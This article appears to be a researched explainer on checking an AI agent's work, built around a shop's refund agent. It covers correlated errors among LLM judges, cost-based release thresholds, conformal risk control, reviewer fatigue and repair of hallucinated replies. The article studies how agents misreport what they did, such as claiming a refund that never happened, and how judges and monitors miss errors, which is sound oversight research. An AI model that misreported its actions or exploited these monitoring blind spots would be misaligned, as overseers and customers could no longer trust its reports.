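| 1 | 20 of 100 |

The middle row uses a value measured by Kohli (2026) in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, which is similar to what a grounding check does. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones.

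A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences, but the correlation was 0.44 on a different task with fixed answers. The shop's two judges may share more or fewer errors than these models, and the shop can find out by running both on refund errors it already knows about.

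Earlier work found the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that graded others by its own answers overrated weaker models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

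A judge can favour models that resemble it for the same reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that all nine judges it tested gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. In one test, a large Qwen model without an answer key judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

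How much a second judge adds can depend on which one comes first. Wang and colleagues looked for phone runs that a model misjudged under at least four of five judging methods. By this measure, GPT-5 mini wrongly accepted 18 failed runs, and Qwen2.5-VL also accepted 17 of them, so adding Qwen would have caught almost none of them. Qwen wrongly accepted 71, and GPT-5 mini consistently made the same mistake on only those 17.

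### Do judges favour their own work?

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. This is hard to measure because a model may rate its own answers highly when they really are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore looks only at the judge's own inferior answers. It measures bias as how much more likely the judge is to prefer such an answer than a similarly poor one from an equally capable model.

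Stricter comparisons of this kind can change the result. In the raw scores from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 appeared to favour its own work by 0.86 points and Grok 4.3 appeared to mark its own down by 0.67. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences. Wang and colleagues also found no systematic leniency, and their Qwen judge accepted failed runs from its own model family less often than those from other families.

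For the shop, shared mistakes, such as the same wrong reading of "my jacket", are probably a bigger problem than favouritism.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use a judge from another company | In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at 0.39 across companies and 0.44 within them | Adds little independence |
| Hide the closing message | Raised Advani's average AUROC by 0.03 | Also hides the claims that need checking |
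| Show evidence the agent didn't write | Raised F1 by about 13 points in *AJ-Bench* | The judge needs access to the system, and looking things up takes time |
| Use deterministic tests | On one set of phone tasks, fixed rules were right 95% of the time and judges 89% to 92% | Someone has to write each test |

Deterministic tests, which always give the same verdict for the same data, were also the most reliable when they accepted work. When the rules in Wang and colleagues' study marked a phone task as successful, they were right 99% of the time, compared with 80% to 94% for the judges. But the rules rejected 13% of the tasks that had succeeded.

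Hiding the closing message isn't practical for the shop, because the false promise may be in it. The shop could instead have one model turn the message into plain claims, such as "refund issued, $240", and give a judge only those claims and the records. That should remove the confident tone and keep the content, although none of these studies tested it.

The records should show what changed in the outside system. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, gives its judges a list of database changes after each run. For a refund, the equivalent is the payment provider's list from before and after the run.

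Ordinary software can check that list, so the judge's time is better spent on whether the customer wanted a refund at all.

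## How does a check's score become a decision?

The shop turns a score into a decision by comparing the likely cost of a mistake with the cost of preventing it. If a review costs $4 and a wrong refund costs $100, the agent should pay without review only when the refund is more than 96% likely to be right. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated and the reviewers stay alert, and a good threshold may stop working within a month.

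### The possible responses

| Response | Refund example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Pay the $240 and send the reply | An error is unlikely or cheap |
| Repair | Replace "return postage is free" with the policy's wording | The fault is in the text, and a source gives the right version |
| Ask | "Did you mean the blue jacket or the black one?" | Only the customer knows the answer |
| Send to a person | A manager sees the order and the proposed refund | A mistake is expensive and a person could spot it |
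| Block | Refuse a second refund on the same order | A record contradicts the action or a fixed rule forbids it |
| Sample for later study | Release as usual, then re-examine 300 random refunds a week | The shop wants to know what its other checks miss |

Agent platforms already offer several of these. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person for approval or hand back control so that the person can change the details of the action.

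### What has to finish before the payment

Anything that could make the payment wrong has to be settled before the agent pays. For a refund, that includes the customer's identity, the order, the amount, and whether someone has already refunded it. A payment on the wrong order is what *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls a silent failure, because no error message prompts the agent to check the payment.

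A correct result doesn't show that the agent checked first. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses the example of an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge and then notify the customer. The agent might refund the right amount without confirming that the charge was a duplicate, but an agent that skips this check will sooner or later refund a genuine charge. The software can prevent this by keeping a list of required facts and refusing the refund call until the agent has established each one for that order.

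The reply needs its own check after the payment, because no checker can confirm "I've refunded $240" until the refund exists. The shop should query the account before sending the reply. Checks that affect neither the money nor the customer's next decision, such as a review of the agent's tone or a weekly audit, can wait until after the reply is sent.

### Deriving a release rule

Suppose an output has probability p of being right, an accepted error costs L, and a review costs c and catches every error. Releasing the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, while reviewing it costs c. Release is cheaper when

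(1 − p) × L < c

which rearranges to

p > 1 − c/L

With c = $4 and L = $100, the threshold is 1 − 0.04 = 96%. If a mistake costs $20, the threshold falls to 80%, and if a mistake costs $1,000, it rises to 99.6%. The shop therefore shouldn't use one threshold for everything its agent does. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules of this kind to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how to balance errors against the cost of rejecting a case.

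Reviewers miss some errors. If a review catches only a share k of them, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(kL). With k at one half, it drops from 96% to 92%, because a weak review is less often worth doing. Outputs between 92% and 96% then skip review even though they are no safer than before, so it may be better to improve the review.

The rule fails if p is wrong. On Sánchez's finance questions, for example, GPT-5.6-sol reported 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. A shop that trusted the 98% would release all of those answers without review, saving $4 on each but losing an expected $18. It should recalibrate such scores against past outcomes before applying the rule.

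### Choosing among more than two responses

The same comparison works for any number of responses. For each one, the shop adds its price to the expected cost of the errors it would leave behind. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, use this method to choose what to do with each tool call. Their simulation assumes that an automatic verification leaves 42% of errors and a human approval leaves 4%. If the verification costs $0.50, the approval $4 and a mistake $100, the expected costs are:

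| Chance that the refund is wrong | Release | Verify automatically | Send to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **$0.50** | $0.71 | $4.02 |
| 5% | $5.00 | **$2.60** | $4.20 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $4.70 | **$4.40** |

CASEL also takes into account whether an action is reversible. It can try a reversible change in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. It can't do that with an irreversible payment, so it sends risky payments to a person.

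In the simulation, every method had the same computing budget. When scrutiny went to the actions most likely to be wrong, 14.75% of runs included at least one seriously harmful error, compared with 7.02% under CASEL. When CASEL could only verify, whatever the action, the figure rose to 15.53%, so most of its benefit came from matching the response to the action.

A simpler rule did about as well. It ranked actions by the chance of error multiplied by its consequence and gave the top-ranked ones the strongest available check, which brought the figure down to 5.82%. But it sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL. Zhang and colleagues assumed values for how well each response works, so these results show how the rules compare in a simulator, not how many errors a real shop would prevent.

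### Working through 10,000 outputs

Suppose the shop's agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Released | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The checker is well worth having, though it may look poor to the person who opens its flags, because only 30% of them are real errors. Without any review, the 500 errors would cost $50,000. Reviewing everything would cost $40,000. Reviewing only the flagged outputs costs $5,400, and the 100 missed errors cost another $10,000, for a total of $15,400.

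The release rule leads to the same decisions as this policy, because a flagged output is 70% likely to be right, which is below the 96% threshold, and an unflagged one is 98.8% likely to be right.

If the agent improves until only 0.5% of its outputs are wrong, the same checker raises 1,035 flags, 40 of them on wrong outputs. Reviewing them all costs $4,140 and prevents $4,000 of losses, so the reviews now cost more than they save. A flagged output is now 96.1% likely to be right, just above the threshold. To make reviews worthwhile again, the shop would need a stricter criterion for flagging or cheaper reviews.

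### Coverage and risk

Researchers call this approach selective prediction, where a system answers some cases and holds back the rest. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases that the system answers, and risk as the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example above, coverage is 86.5% and risk is 1.16%. Moving the threshold to lower risk also lowers coverage. Plotting risk at every level of coverage gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means fewer errors on average across those levels.

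A better score can let a model answer many more questions at an error rate the user will accept. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared small models' checks of their own answers to multiple-choice science questions with a score based on each answer's likelihood. When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered only the 80% of questions with the highest scores, self-checking cut the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. If the user would accept 10% errors, the model could answer 46.3% of the questions instead of 0.9%. On a second set of questions, self-checking improved on the same likelihood score by much less, and another likelihood score beat both.

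Even a perfect score can't avoid holding some outputs back. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share as

(base error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

when each output is simply right or wrong. For an agent that is wrong 5% of the time and a target of 1%, this is 0.04 ÷ 0.99, or about 4%. The shop would have to hold back 404 of its 10,000 outputs even if every one of them was an error. A language model in Kotte's tests that got 24% wrong would have to hold back at least 15.6% to reach a 10% target. This calculation takes a minute and can show that a target is unrealistic before anyone builds a checker.

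### Putting a limit on the error rate

A threshold chosen by trial and error may have looked good by luck. Conformal methods choose it in a way that limits this risk. In the version that Kotte tests, the shop would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a target, such as at most 1% errors among released refunds, and a confidence level, such as 90%.
2. Collect past refunds whose correctness it knows and which it didn't use to build the checker.
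3. Start with the strictest threshold and calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the refunds that would pass.
4. Loosen the threshold step by step while the limit stays at or below 1%, and stop at the first failure.

The 90% describes the procedure for setting the threshold, and doesn't mean that a particular refund is 90% likely to be right. At most 10% of the time, the sample of past refunds will be unlucky and produce a threshold that misses the target.

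The method needs a lot of data when the target is strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact limit for yes-or-no errors. With that limit, the shop would need 230 reviewed refunds with no errors to support a 1% target at 90% confidence, or 388 with one error. A cruder formula that Kotte also tests would need nearly 15,000 refunds with no errors. At targets of 20% or less, the best of Kotte's formulas certified a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset and score, mostly because the models made too many mistakes to begin with.

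Steps from the same agent run also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they tend to succeed or fail together. CASEL's test of a threshold of this kind used only one randomly chosen step from each run.

An agent can also use conformal methods to decide when to ask the user. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that scores several possible actions and keeps those above a threshold. The threshold is calibrated so that the kept actions include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. The shop's agent could handle two jacket orders the same way if its lookup returns both.

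The guarantee depends on accurate labels. *Conf-Gen* (2026) applied the idea to web agents that could make several independent attempts at a task. A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time, and with more attempts the method could guarantee a nearly 80% chance that at least one would succeed. But a judge model labeled the attempts as successes or failures, so its errors carry over into the guarantee. Making several attempts is also safe only in a simulation, because in a real shop an agent that attempts a refund three times could issue three refunds.

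### When future cases differ from past ones

All of these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the labelled ones. Kotte transferred thresholds to new datasets where the models' base error rate was above the target, and the error rate among released outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A monitor that received the correct answer after every case avoided this by certifying nothing in any of the 16 transfers, but a live system rarely gets such answers in time.

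A threshold can stop meeting its error limit when only the mix of cases changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated thresholds on multiple-choice questions and then changed the proportion of questions from each group. The standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group solved the problem for two of three small models on one benchmark, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. For the shop, refunds to gift cards might need their own threshold, and so their own few hundred labelled cases.

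A low average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in the fields that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that fields such as the recipient's account made up about 12% of the fields in its test calls. If 1% of all fields are allowed to be wrong and every error falls in that group, about 8% of the group is wrong. The shop should measure errors in the payee and the amount separately from errors in the note to the customer.

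Conditions also change while a system is running. Rao and colleagues' report for NIST records that practitioners want a performance baseline and a "deviation threshold" that triggers a review when results move too far from it. The report maps such problems but prescribes no procedure, and it lists how often to monitor as an open question. Many companies cannot yet measure the problem. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by the monitoring company Splunk. In that survey, 85% called it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it.

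The random sample in the first table is the shop's best way to detect drift, because it includes released refunds that no checker flagged, but it works slowly. At a 1.16% error rate, 300 released refunds contain three or four errors on average. If the rate doubled, the shop would expect about seven, but chance alone would produce seven or more in about 6% of weeks when the rate hadn't changed. Four weeks of samples would usually make a doubling clear. Some mistakes surface only when a customer reads a bank statement, so the most recent weeks look better than they were.

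### What happens to the people who review

The calculations so far assume that the quality of a $4 review stays constant over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

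Better code could explain some of this, since the agents received updates during the study and nobody measured the quality of their work directly. But reviewers who approved more tended to comment less, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Fatigue or habit plausibly explains part of it too.

Too many approval requests can lead users to turn off review altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that in 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. Some of these users faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user couldn't make an informed choice.

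In the 10,000-output example, reviewers who caught only 70% of the flagged errors would miss 120, more than the 100 that the checker missed. The shop could measure the share of errors reviewers catch by adding a few refunds with known errors to the queue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks, dropping targets for the number of cases they clear, and not letting anyone approve a case if they benefit from its approval.

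Reviewers need different information for different decisions. AWS distinguishes an "evaluator" pattern, in which a person judges whether the agent's recommendation is correct, from a "gate" pattern, in which a person decides whether a high-risk action may go ahead. A low confidence score can help in the evaluator pattern. It helps less at a gate, because the agent has already chosen the action and would presumably rate it as correct, so the reviewer needs independent evidence. AWS also advises against running evaluations on anything the reviewer could check in ten seconds.

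That advice fits the evidence on overconfidence, although the distinction is less sharp than it sounds. An agent can propose an action it rates only 60% likely to be right, and a low score at the gate is still a good reason to stop.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates at each step compound over a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real failures aren't independent, because later steps use the results of earlier ones.

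Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this with coding agents. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, based on the histories of 140 real software projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests grade its work on every request, but the agent never sees the results. The "broken assumptions" of the title are errors the agent didn't notice, not unstated premises in a request.

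Ten models completed 95% of the requests on average when they took them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. When earlier work had passed its tests, models built on their own code almost as successfully as on human developers' code. But after an unnoticed failure, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request did on the developers' code.

The researchers then added a check. After each failed request, the agent got one message saying that verification had failed and one chance to make a repair. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. But the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points, because the agents made repairs without knowing what they were looking for.

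A specific message works better than a bare "verification failed". For two models, repeating the bare message for up to eight rounds raised the share of repaired failures from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little gain after the fourth round. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message. The shop should therefore return "the account shows a refund of $24, not $240" instead of "check failed". A confidence score contains no such detail, and in an earlier study it beat a random number on only one of two sets of tasks.

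Occasional false alarms did little harm. Randomly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, though rejecting half of them wiped out most of the benefit. False alarms would probably do more harm in payments, where a needless "repair" could mean a second refund.

BOBA-Bench's hidden tests came from the developers' work, so they were far more reliable than most live checks. Having another model review the code couldn't replace these tests. When the ten models reviewed finished code, half of it wrong, they were right 53% of the time. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

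Errors can spread through an agent's memory in the same way. If the shop's agent saves "return postage is free" as a fact, it may repeat the promise to every later customer. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends a grounding check before anything enters memory, with stricter thresholds for riskier uses. If a false statement turns up later, the software should hold everything the agent saved in that session until it has been rechecked, and warn any other agents that may have read it.

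A running limit on risk, one possible safeguard for long tasks, did badly in CASEL's simulation. The software added up the expected harm of each directly executed action and required extra checks once the total reached a limit. With the same amount of computation, the share of runs with a seriously harmful error rose from 7.02% to 11.82%. The total tended to reach the limit late in a run, so the extra checks went to whatever actions came last, even if they were harmless.

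### Repairing a flagged answer

If a reply contains an unsupported sentence, the shop can repair it without starting again by deleting the claim, replacing it with text from the source, or having a model rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared these three repairs on 916 answers from RAGTruth that a detector had flagged.

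In one example, the source states that a woman could receive a 15-year prison term, and the answer adds that police arrested her on March 26. Deletion removed the whole claim, including the prison term, which the source supports. The other two methods dropped the date and kept the prison term.

| Repair | Text kept | Answers that a Llama judge still marked as containing unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
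| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Rewrite it | 80.1% | 70.5% |

Replacement with source text fell between the other two methods, with 69.1% of answers still marked as faulty. All three judge models ranked the methods in the same order, but the share of answers they marked varied widely. After rewriting, one judge still marked 65% of the answers and another marked 98%. The order is therefore more believable than any of the percentages.

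The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Of the claims its checker flagged that the researchers could match to the human labels, only 40% were unsupported. The later relabelling showed that RAGTruth's annotators had missed many errors, so some of these edits may have been improvements. Nobody measured whether readers found the repaired answers more useful.

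A repair can keep more text without keeping more meaning. In one restaurant description, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the atmosphere with a sentence about the menu, and the study's measure counted the replacement as retained content. A repaired reply therefore needs another check before it goes out, partly to confirm that it still answers the customer.

For the false promise of free postage, the best of the three repairs is to copy the policy's sentence, because deleting the promise would leave the customer to discover the charge later. For an unsupported "I've refunded $240", the first step is to check the account. If the refund never happened, deleting the sentence would make the reply accurate but leave the customer without the money.
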